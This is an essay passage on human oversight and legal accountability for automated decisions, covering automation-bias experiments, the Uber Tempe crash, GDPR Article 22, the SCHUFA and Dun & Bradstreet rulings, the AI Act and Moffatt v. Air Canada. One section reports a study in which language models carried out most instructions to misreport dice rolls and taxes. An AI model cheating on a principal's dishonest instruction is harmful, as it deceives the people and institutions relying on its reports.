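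Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021) point out in *Computer Says No* that people who make decisions with the help of software usually remain responsible for the decision but have no say in whether their employer introduces the software. Their employers also expect them to decide faster than before, while checking suggestions they may only partly understand.

### Overrides in Poland

From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Jędrzej Niklas, Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Katarzyna Szymielewicz examined the system in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), for the digital-rights foundation Panoptykon. Caseworkers could change the profile the computer chose, but official figures showed that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. Critics attributed this to lack of time,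 fear of trouble with superiors and a belief that the computer was objective. The government abolished the profiling in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal objected to its legal basis.

The low figure does not prove that the caseworkers were careless, because careful caseworkers would also have changed very few profiles if 99 in a hundred had been right. The figure may also miss some disagreement, since a caseworker who could guess how the scoring worked might have adjusted the answers to get the profile she wanted. But a government that calls such a system advisory should be able to show that its staff treat the output as advice, and this figure is little evidence that they do.

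### Green's review of oversight policies

Many governments rely on the same safeguard. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected 41 documents that require or recommend it. They include 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court cases about controversial American risk-assessment tools. He found three approaches:

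- Some documents restrict decisions that are "solely" automated.
- Some insist that a person must be free to depart from the algorithm's recommendation.
- The strictest demand "meaningful" oversight, in which the person can override the algorithm, understands how it works, and considers other relevant information.

An organisation can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having a person sign them. Giving that person the freedom to disagree also helps less than one might expect. Police officers in London who checked the matches of a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. American judges erred in the other direction, often overriding recommendations to release defendants before trial. They were also often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score.

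Green treats both as failures of oversight. The evidence about the judges is mixed, because a judge who detains somebody against the recommendation may have information the algorithm lacks. Such information is a much less plausible explanation for a consistent difference between Black and white defendants.

Green thinks the requirements for meaningful oversight either fail to improve decisions or are very hard to meet. In several experiments, explanations of an algorithm's output did not help people use it well, and some made people trust wrong recommendations more. Training reduces people's tendency to defer to a machine but does not remove that tendency. Green also sees the task as contradictory, because an agency buys an algorithm that predicts better than its staff and then asks the staff to find the algorithm's mistakes.

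In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, and upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without it. Green objects that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so a score that isn't allowed to change any is useless.

Green surveyed the policies more systematically than the evidence, and many of the experiments he cites used laypeople, not professionals. He also mentions a study that goes against his conclusion. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen reports of child neglect use a risk score, and for a time a technical fault produced wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that the staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, although nobody had told them about the fault.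 They had other information about each family, which gave them a reason to disagree.

Green proposes instead that an agency justify its choice in writing before it uses an algorithm. It would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan. Digital humanists could easily accept this because it puts responsibility on the people who decide to use the system.

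### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output even when other information shows that it is wrong. It can lead people to act on bad advice, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Recent experiments have found it among professionals who had strong reasons to be careful.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to judge its output critically. Half could consult ordinary answers from ChatGPT, and the other half could consult answers in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases. The first group scored about 85 per cent on diagnostic reasoning and the second about 73 per cent, although the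 doctors were free to ignore the answers or check them against other sources. The sample is small and the patients were fictional, but the study suggests that a course on AI is not enough to protect doctors from being misled by its errors.

People also seem to accept more automated mistakes when disagreeing takes more effort. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check AI suggestions in a labelling task. Participants who had to correct any mistake they reported accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to report it. A bank officer might likewise let more wrong refusals stand if he can confirm a refusal with one click but must justify overturning it in writing.

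Overseers can lose their skills as well. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish endoscopy centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find polyps during colonoscopies. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025) reports that, in examinations carried out without the AI, the share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent after its introduction. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so something else may explain the fall. If the AI was the cause, the doctors became worse at the task they need to do well to notice when it misses something.

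The best evidence that people and software can work well together comes from a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, whose results Veronica Hernström and colleagues published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025. The researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to one of two procedures. In one, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the other, software rated each scan's risk and marked suspicious areas, then one radiologist read most of the scans and two read those with the highest risk. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI, compared with 5.0 without it. False alarms rose only slightly, from 1.4 to 1.5 per cent, and the radiologists using AI did 44 per cent fewer readings.

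This trial is far larger than the other studies and took place in a real clinic, but it measured how well radiologists and software did together, not how often a radiologist noticed that the software was wrong. The radiologists could also see the scan, whereas an officer who sees only Anna's score has nothing to compare it with.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone analyzed 106 earlier experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination tended to outperform them, but when the AI was better, adding people tended to make the results worse. Oversight therefore seems to work best when the overseer knows something the system doesn't. This counts against the common plan of automating a task because machines do it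 better and then asking people to supervise them.

### Cheating through a machine

The person who gives a system its instructions is also part of the process, and may use the system to avoid admitting what she is doing. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this with a game of dice. Participants saw ten rolls and earned one US cent for each point they reported, up to six cents a roll, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others instructed a machine to do it. The first study had 597 participants. The second had 801 and let people choose whether to delegate. The results were almost the same:

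| How the rolls were reported | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| The participant reported each roll | About 95% |
| The participant told the machine what to report for each number | About 75% |
| The participant chose the examples from which the machine learned | About 50% |
| The participant set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A participant using rules had to write down that a two should count as a six to make the machine misreport a roll, while one using the dial only had to indicate that she cared about profit. Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions make cheating easier because people can avoid admitting to themselves what they have asked for. The four conditions are not perfectly comparable, since turning a dial is a less definite act than making a false report. The sums were also tiny, but the differences between conditions are large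 and appeared in both studies.

In another study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, and about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, by the writers' own account. Participants asked machines to cheat no more often than they asked people. But across the dice game and a similar game about tax, human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat fully, although they earned more if they obeyed. The language models carried out about 60 per cent in the tax game and 95 per cent in the dice game. Adding an explicit ban on false reports to each instruction reduced the models' cheating. The researchers tested models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, so the exact rates may no longer hold.

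These results support digital humanists in one respect. An employee may refuse a manager's request to do something dishonest, and a bank that replaces him with software loses that check. But putting a person in charge of the process doesn't guarantee honest decisions. A bank manager who would never write the rule "refuse customers from poor districts" might willingly tell an AI agent to maximise profit without asking how it will do so. If the bank made her write down which applicants the agent may refuse, and why, she would find it harder to overlook what she had ordered.

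### Moral crumple zones

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the operators of automated systems often take the blame when systems they had little control over fail. She compares them to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, because blaming them protects the system's reputation and the people who built it.

One of her examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel indicated that it was closed, because the light showed the command the valve had received and not its actual position. The operators misunderstood what was happening and reduced the emergency cooling. They made a mistake and received much of the blame, but other people had designed the panel that misled them.

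Green describes a more recent case from Detroit, where police arrested an innocent Black man after a false match by facial recognition software. The companies behind the software blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who called their work sloppy. Yet the chief had said that the software was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The investigators should have checked the match, but it was not their decision to use such software. A human oversight policy that names investigators as the safeguard makes it seem natural to blame them.

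An operator who gets the blame may deserve some of it. Elish's idea applies to the extent that the blame exceeds the operator's control, so one has to find out how much control the operator really had.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

Investigators recorded one such case almost second by second. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, with Rafaela Vasquez in the driver's seat to monitor it. It struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

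| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6.0 | Vasquez looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | The car's radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discards her previous movements at each change |
| 1.2 | The software predicts a collision but suppresses braking for one second |
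| 1.0 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds, and the software plans to slow the car gradually |
| 0.02 | Vasquez starts to steer |

The software never recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for people who cross the road away from a crossing. Uber knew that people do this, because it trained its operators to expect them.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. Her phone had been streaming a television programme for the whole trip, and she spent about a third of the driving time looking down. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article on the website of the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone in her position to respond instantly. That question makes the task sound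 harder than it was for somebody watching the road. But somebody who waited for the alarm could not have stopped in time, since the car needed about two seconds to stop and the alarm came a fifth of a second before the impact.

Uber had made operators more likely to fail and their failures more dangerous. It switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking during automated driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming perfect sensors, and found that the braking would have prevented the collision in 17 of them. About five months before the crash, Uber cut the number of operators per car from two to one. Its managers also seldom watched the in-car videos of operators, although these had shown 18 operators breaking the ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018.

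Uber said it had suppressed sudden braking because false alarms could have caused violent manoeuvres, and had switched off Volvo's system because the two radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could have received conflicting commands. It also said that a new tablet had simplified the operators' notes, so one person could do both jobs and the company could run more cars. In each case Uber relied on an attentive operator to deal with emergencies. These reasons are understandable, but after the crash the company found a way to keep Volvo's braking switched on, put a second operator back in the car and installed a camera system that alerts an operator who looks away for several seconds. According to Fortune (2019), it also told the NTSB that its new software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact.

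The NTSB called Uber's poor safety culture a contributing factor and wrote that people are very bad at monitoring automation for failures. The more reliable a system is, the more likely its operator is to stop paying attention. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode, which helps to explain why her attention might have drifted but does not explain why she had a television programme running.

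The legal consequences were less evenly distributed. Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, and in 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. In 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation (Shepardson, 2023, *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*). The offence is a felony, but a court could later reclassify it as something less serious (NHPR, 2023, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*). According to Fox News, her lawyers claimed that she had been looking at a messaging app for Uber's employees while the programme played. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury decided whether that was true.

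Vasquez deserves some of the blame because she could have watched the road and knew that it was her job, so she was not simply a crumple zone. The NTSB named her conduct as the probable cause, but it does not assign blame, so its finding does not settle how much she deserves. The managers who removed the second operator and seldom checked the videos could have prevented the death more reliably than she could, and they had more time to think about it. Elish's description fits the criminal proceedings, in which only Vasquez, the operator in the car, was sentenced.

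### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio, who helped to distinguish the four responsibility gaps, and the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define what was missing in cases like this. Campaigners and diplomats had been demanding "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons without agreeing on what it meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the two philosophers proposed a pair of conditions, which they developed from Fischer and Ravizza's account of responsibility:

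- Tracking: the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- Tracing: it must be possible to trace what the system does to at least one person who understands what it can do, and who also understands that others may fairly hold her responsible for it.

Neither condition requires anyone to approve each decision. A nursery thermostat can track the parents' reasons while they are asleep. A person who presses the button every time does not meet the tracing condition if she has no idea what the machine will do.

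The Uber car clearly failed the tracking condition when it drove itself. A person in the road is one of the strongest reasons to brake, and the software did not respond to it. It even held back the brakes after predicting the collision. The problem remains even if, as Uber could argue, the system consisted of both the car and Vasquez. Together they would have responded to Herzberg if Vasquez had been watching, but a system that needs uninterrupted human attention to respond to pedestrians will sometimes fail, and Uber had evidence from its own cameras that attention lapsed.

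The tracing condition is harder to judge. Vasquez knew that others would hold her responsible, and her training had covered the system's limitations. But she had not chosen how the car would brake, and a single operator could not replace the safeguards that her employer had removed. The engineers knew how the software handled emergencies, and the operations managers knew that some operators used their phones. Somebody needed to put these facts together, but Uber had no dedicated safety manager and had given the task to its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management. One can trace the death to particular managers' decisions, so this is probably not a responsibility gap. Still, it is doubtful that any of them understood the whole risk, as the tracing condition requires.

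The tracking condition also has a weakness, because people have to agree on which reasons are relevant before they can apply it. Uber's engineers wanted to keep the car from braking violently for objects that weren't there, because such braking could cause accidents. In that respect the car did respond to its designers' reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can rightly reply that a pedestrian's life is the more important reason. But then applying the condition depends on a moral judgement about how the car ought to behave, which the condition cannot supply.

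The more awkward consequence for digital humanists is that people can have control over a system without making its decisions. A driverless car could be under meaningful human control with nobody at the wheel if it reliably braked for pedestrians and its maker had appointed people who understood it and answered for it. The Uber car was not under such control, even though somebody was at the wheel.

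### Measuring control

An overseer controls a decision to the extent that the outcome would have been different if the system had been wrong. The number of times he overrides it does not measure this, as two invented loan officers show. Each reviews the bank's 20,000 refusals, of which 100 are wrong:

| | Wrong refusals overturned | Correct refusals overturned | Total overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
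| First officer, who reads the files | 80 of 100 | 398 of 19,900 | 478 |
| Second officer, who picks refusals at random | 2 of 100 | 476 of 19,900 | 478 |

Both reviewers override the software in about 2.4 per cent of cases, but only the first has any real control over whether the bank treats people like Anna fairly. He overturns 80 per cent of the wrong refusals and only 2 per cent of the correct ones. Most of his overrides are still mistakes, because correct refusals far outnumber wrong ones. If the bank judged him by the number of his mistakes, it would teach him to stop overriding the software.

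Nobody knows in advance which refusals are wrong, so the bank would have to create some that are. It could add invented applications with known errors to the officer's work, as airports add images of weapons to the X-rays their staff inspect. It could also leave out the score for a random sample of real files and see whether he decides differently when he has to judge first. Green mentions experiments in which people who made a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion then worked better with it.

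Other measurements would show whether the officer has the means to do his job. The bank's records should show how long he spends on each file, whether his overrides take effect, and what happens to officers who often disagree with the system. If he catches most of the planted errors but his supervisor reverses his decisions, he understands the system but lacks authority. If he catches almost none of them with two minutes per file but most of them with ten, he needs more time.

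The same test helps to assign blame fairly. Suppose the officer finds 80 of the 100 wrong refusals when he has ten minutes for each file, and 5 when he has two. If the managers have seen these results and still give him two minutes, 75 people a year will be wrongly refused because of the timetable. The managers should answer for those refusals, even though the officer may have signed all 75 letters.

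## How law assigns automated decisions to people

Legislators can keep people answerable for automated decisions in three main ways. They can require a person to make the decision, let a computer make it but give the people affected a right to contest the result, or make an organisation pay for any harm the decision causes, no matter who or what made it. European law uses all three, sometimes in the same article.

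### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

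Legal limits on automated decisions are older than most of the software they now govern. A French law of 1978 forbade courts to base a judgment about someone's behaviour on an automated profile. It allowed authorities and companies to use such profiles, but not as the only basis for a decision. The EU adopted a similar rule in its Data Protection Directive of 1995.

Article 22 has three exceptions. Anna's bank may leave the refusal to software if:

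- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with her,
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or
- she has explicitly consented.

If the bank relies on the contract or on her consent, it must at least let Anna put her side of the case, contest the refusal and have a person intervene. The bank did not take this duty seriously, because it left her letter unopened.

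The exceptions make Article 22 weaker than the Vienna Manifesto's demand that people make such decisions. Suppose the bank may lawfully let its software refuse 20,000 applicants a year, and 200 of them complain. A person then reviews only 1% of the refusals. That review may miss the hundred or so applicants whom the software confused with someone else, because people who don't know why the bank refused them have little reason to complain.

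Lawyers long disagreed about whether Article 22 forbids solely automated decisions or only lets people object to them. In *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*, Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022) pointed out that the answer has far-reaching consequences for companies, authorities and the people concerned. If Article 22 gave people only a right to object, the bank could automate every refusal and wait for objections. In 2023 the EU's highest court called the provision a "prohibition in principle", which applies even if nobody invokes it.

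Article 22 also applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In guidelines from 2018, Europe's data protection authorities wrote that an organisation cannot avoid the article by inventing human involvement. They said the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in April 2023, in a case about drivers whom Uber had blocked from its app for alleged fraud. Uber said that its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic. Loan refusals would probably still fall under Article 22 if a loan officer signed forty of them without opening a file.

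### When a score is the decision

Companies can also try to avoid Article 22 by dividing the work. One firm calculates a score and says it decides nothing, while another receives the score and says its own staff decide. The Court of Justice of the EU dealt with this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency whose scores were at issue.

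A lender refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It added that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint, and she went to court. The judges in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

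The Court found that three conditions have to be met, and that SCHUFA's scoring met them:

- There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, but the Court read it broadly enough to include the result of calculating somebody's creditworthiness.
- The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically.
- It must have legal effects or affect the person similarly significantly. According to the Wiesbaden judges, a bank that received an insufficient score refused the loan in almost all cases.

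The score therefore counts as a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court's main reason was that a narrower reading would leave a gap in people's protection. OQ would have had a right to an explanation but no way to get one, because SCHUFA could refuse on the ground that it had made no decision, and the lender generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. This is much like the gap in accountability that philosophers describe, and the Court closed it by giving the duty to explain to SCHUFA, which had the information.

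Scoring of this kind is now unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. The Wiesbaden judges doubted that German law provided one, because it regulated how companies use scores but not how agencies produce them.

Staudacher's claim that machines don't decide anything and the Court's description of a calculation's result as a decision can both be right. Under Article 22, a decision is anything that has certain effects on a person, whether or not anybody deliberated about it, and the legal duties fall on SCHUFA, not its software.

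The test can be hard to apply. As Verfassungsblog (2023) notes, it was not obvious that the score was a decision, and the Court relied on the Wiesbaden judges' description of how lenders use it. Suppose two banks each refuse 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score. At the first, loan officers follow the score. At the second, they study each applicant's income and debts, and would have refused the same 98 people without the score. The score determines the outcome only at the first bank. To tell the banks apart, a court would need better evidence than refusal rates, such as how the officers decide when they cannot see the score. The Austrian litigation over scoring job seekers, covered in the next section, raised a similar question about a public authority.

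### The right to an explanation

Anna can contest a refusal effectively only if she knows what led to it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU set out what companies have to tell people in her position. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. The agency claimed that its method was a trade secret. It told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it provided suggested that her credit was good.

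An expert appointed by the Vienna administrative court thought that CK should receive the data used about her, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. He also wanted the agency to give her a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether it had told her the truth.

The Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step would satisfy this right, because she could not be expected to understand them. But the agency still had to explain the system, however complex it was. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result. If the real assessment differed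 from the one CK had received, the agency also had to explain the difference.

Suppose the bank's cut-off is 500 points, Anna's score is 470, and the unpaid debt has cost her 80. The bank could tell her that without the debt she would have scored 550 and got the loan. She would see that the debt was not hers, and could demand a correction under another article of the GDPR. This kind of explanation is less useful if the data are right but the model is unfair. If the software had lowered her score for moving house often, the bank could truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan if she had moved less. She would still not know whether people who move often repay less reliably, or whether the bank should hold it against them.

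Trade secrets can limit what the company has to tell the customer, but they do not by themselves entitle it to tell her nothing. Under the ruling, as summarised in Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a court or authority can examine the secret material in private. It then weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much she may see.

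The right to an explanation is worth less if it takes years to enforce. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the agency had told CK too little, or had at least not properly justified withholding more. The decision was final, but the city authority responsible for enforcing it thought the agency had done enough, and more than five years later CK was still waiting for the explanation.

### The attempt to change Article 22

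In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend Article 22 as part of the digital omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The article currently begins with a person's right not to be subject to automated decisions, followed by three exceptions. The amended article would begin by listing those exceptions as the cases in which organisations may make automated decisions. It would also allow an automated decision to count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it instead.

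This would be an important change, because under the 2018 guidelines automation is not necessary if a less intrusive method would work as well. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, objects that a company could justify automation by building its business around it. She works for European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of more than 50 rights organisations. Her objection is a good one, because a bank that had dismissed its loan officers could say that its contracts now required software, although the bank itself had created the need. Anna would still have been able to ask for a person to intervene afterwards, so the proposal would have moved Article 22 from requiring a human decision towards a right to contest an automated one.

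Governments seem to have rejected the change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text by the member states left out the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the states had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists the main amendments to the GDPR in that position, on matters such as pseudonyms, research and breach notices, and mentions none on automated decisions. It is a summary, however, and may omit a smaller amendment.

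Two European Parliament committees published a joint draft in June that largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports that the full Parliament had not adopted a position when the governments agreed theirs. The two sides cannot negotiate a final text until Parliament has a position. On 17 November, Turki (2026), in netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus*, still described the changes to the GDPR as planned. Article 22 therefore still applied in its original wording at the start of December 2026.

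Britain has gone further in the direction the Commission wanted. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows organisations to automate most significant decisions, with stricter rules where they use sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. A British bank can let software make the decision and bring in a person later, without first showing that one of the three European exceptions applies.

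### Oversight and explanation under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness, select job applicants or determine access to public benefits. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or puts it on the market, from the deployer, who uses it. If a bank uses scoring software it bought, the supplier is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

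| Article | Who has the duty | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | The provider | Design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it |
| 26 | The deployer | Follow the instructions, choose overseers with competence, training, authority and support, keep the system's logs, and tell people that it is involved in decisions about them |
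| 86 | The deployer | On request, explain the system's part in a significant decision and the main elements of that decision |

Articles 14 and 26 require that somebody can notice a problem and intervene, but they do not generally require a person to approve each result. Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their face or other bodily features. Two qualified people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, although there are exceptions for police and border authorities.

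The duties match several of the conditions for effective oversight. The Act mentions automation bias, and Article 26 would stop the bank from assigning oversight to an employee who lacks the authority to overturn a refusal. But the Act does not specify how much time the employee must have for each file, and knowing about automation bias did little to protect the trained doctors in the experiment described earlier. These articles also do not require the bank to test its overseers with planted errors, so it could follow the wording closely and still have an overseer who misses most mistakes.

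Article 86 fills a gap in the GDPR. CK had a right to an explanation because no person had decided about her. If a loan officer with real discretion had considered her score and then refused her, Article 22 would not have applied to that refusal. Article 86 also covers such cases because it applies to decisions a deployer makes on the basis of a high-risk system's output. It does not give anyone a right to a different decision.

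These provisions were due to take effect for systems like the bank's in August 2026, but legislators postponed the high-risk duties in another part of the digital omnibus. The European Parliament approved the changes in June, according to its *AI Act* (2026). Clubic's *EDRi : « On a l’impression que la Commission écoute davantage ceux qui enfreignent* reports that the duties now begin in December 2027 and August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses such as lending, hiring and welfare, and the later one to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Article 86 depends on the same definition of high-risk systems, so Anna will probably have to wait for her explanation under it too, and rely on the GDPR until then.

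### Who pays

Somebody who has suffered harm may care more about compensation than about who made the decision. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for cases in which the victim has to prove fault. It would have let courts presume, in certain circumstances, that a defendant's carelessness had caused an AI system's output, and order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement, and later withdrew the proposal.

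The EU adopted a revised Product Liability Directive in 2024, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer must pay for damage caused by a defective product, meaning one that is less safe than people are entitled to expect, even if nobody at the company was careless. The victim normally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but a court can presume either if technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult and the claim is probably right.

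An insulin pump that learns from its user's blood sugar might give her a dangerous overdose. Matthias would say that no one can fairly be held responsible if nobody could have predicted what the pump had learned. Under the directive's preamble, however, a manufacturer that builds a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes.

The manufacturer has a defence, however, if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Member states may exclude this defence in some cases. Where it applies, the patient gets nothing from the manufacturer because nobody could have known about the defect, so a real gap in culpability can become a gap in compensation.

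The directive would not help Anna because it covers death, injury, and damage to property and private data, while a refused loan is a purely financial loss. She would have to claim under the GDPR, which gives people a right to compensation if an organisation harms them by breaking its rules. If she borrows the 10,000 euros from another lender for three years at 9 per cent instead of 6, she pays about 500 euros more in interest. If she shows that the bank broke the rules and that this caused her loss, the bank can escape liability only by proving that it was not responsible for what went wrong. The withdrawn directive could have made it easier to bring other claims for losses like hers.

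### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In a small Canadian case, Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility for its website's chatbot. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and he looked for a flight on the site. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at once and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Its answer linked to another page, which stated that the airline did not grant the reduction after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

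In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to mean, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it, because the chatbot was part of the website and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one page against another. Rivers awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

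The case gives digital humanism only limited support. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. More importantly, the airline would probably have lost even if the chatbot had been a responsible agent. If a call-centre employee had given Moffatt the same wrong answer, the airline would ordinarily still have had to pay, even though the employee would be a full moral agent. Companies are liable for their employees' mistakes because the employees work for them, not because the employees are incapable of responsibility.

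### UNESCO and California

The clearest official statement of the principle comes from UNESCO, the United Nations' organisation for education, science and culture. Its 193 member states adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2021. Under the Recommendation, states should ensure that ethical and legal responsibility can always be attributed to "physical persons or to existing legal entities". They should not give AI systems legal personality, which rules out electronic persons. The Recommendation also states that, as a rule, people should not leave life-and-death decisions to AI.

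The recommendation allows people to hand over control in limited contexts, as long as they keep final responsibility. In that respect it is closer to Dodig-Crnkovic's layers of responsibility than to the Vienna Manifesto's clause on decisions. It is not binding, so a person wronged by a government cannot sue on the basis of the recommendation alone.

California chose a narrower rule with legal force. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill called the No Robo Bosses Act in October 2025 because he thought it burdened employers even when their software was harmless. In 2026 the state adopted a law against firing decisions made by AI alone. The law addresses one of the most serious decisions an employer can make about an employee, but the word "alone" causes the same difficulty as "solely" in Article 22. If a manager confirms fifty dismissals in ten minutes, the AI has not made those decisions alone,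 even though the manager spent an average of only 12 seconds on each.

Separate regulations by California's privacy agency offer a possible way to deal with this. From January 2027, they restrict automated technology for significant decisions, including those about jobs and loans, if no person is properly involved. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, examine it with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The busy manager would fail this test unless he had looked at more than the list of names.

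### What the rules assume about machines

Most of these rules would still apply even if digital humanists were wrong about machines. Suppose engineers built an AI agent that met all of List's conditions for responsibility, and Anna's bank used it to decide on loans.

| Technique | Examples | Does it need the claim that machines cannot be responsible? |
|---|---|---|
| Requiring a human decision | Article 22's prohibition, the double check on biometric matches, California's law on dismissals | Only if the reason for it is that a responsible agent must decide |
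| Giving a right to contest | Human intervention under Article 22, explanations under the GDPR and Article 86 | No |
| Making an organisation pay | Product liability, compensation under the GDPR, *Moffatt* | No |

The bank would still have to pay for the new agent's mistakes, as it does for its employees' mistakes. Anna would also still need a right to contest the refusal, because a responsible agent can be wrong. Judges are considered responsible even though people can appeal their decisions. Only the requirement that a person hear her complaint would need a new justification, since another machine might do this equally well.

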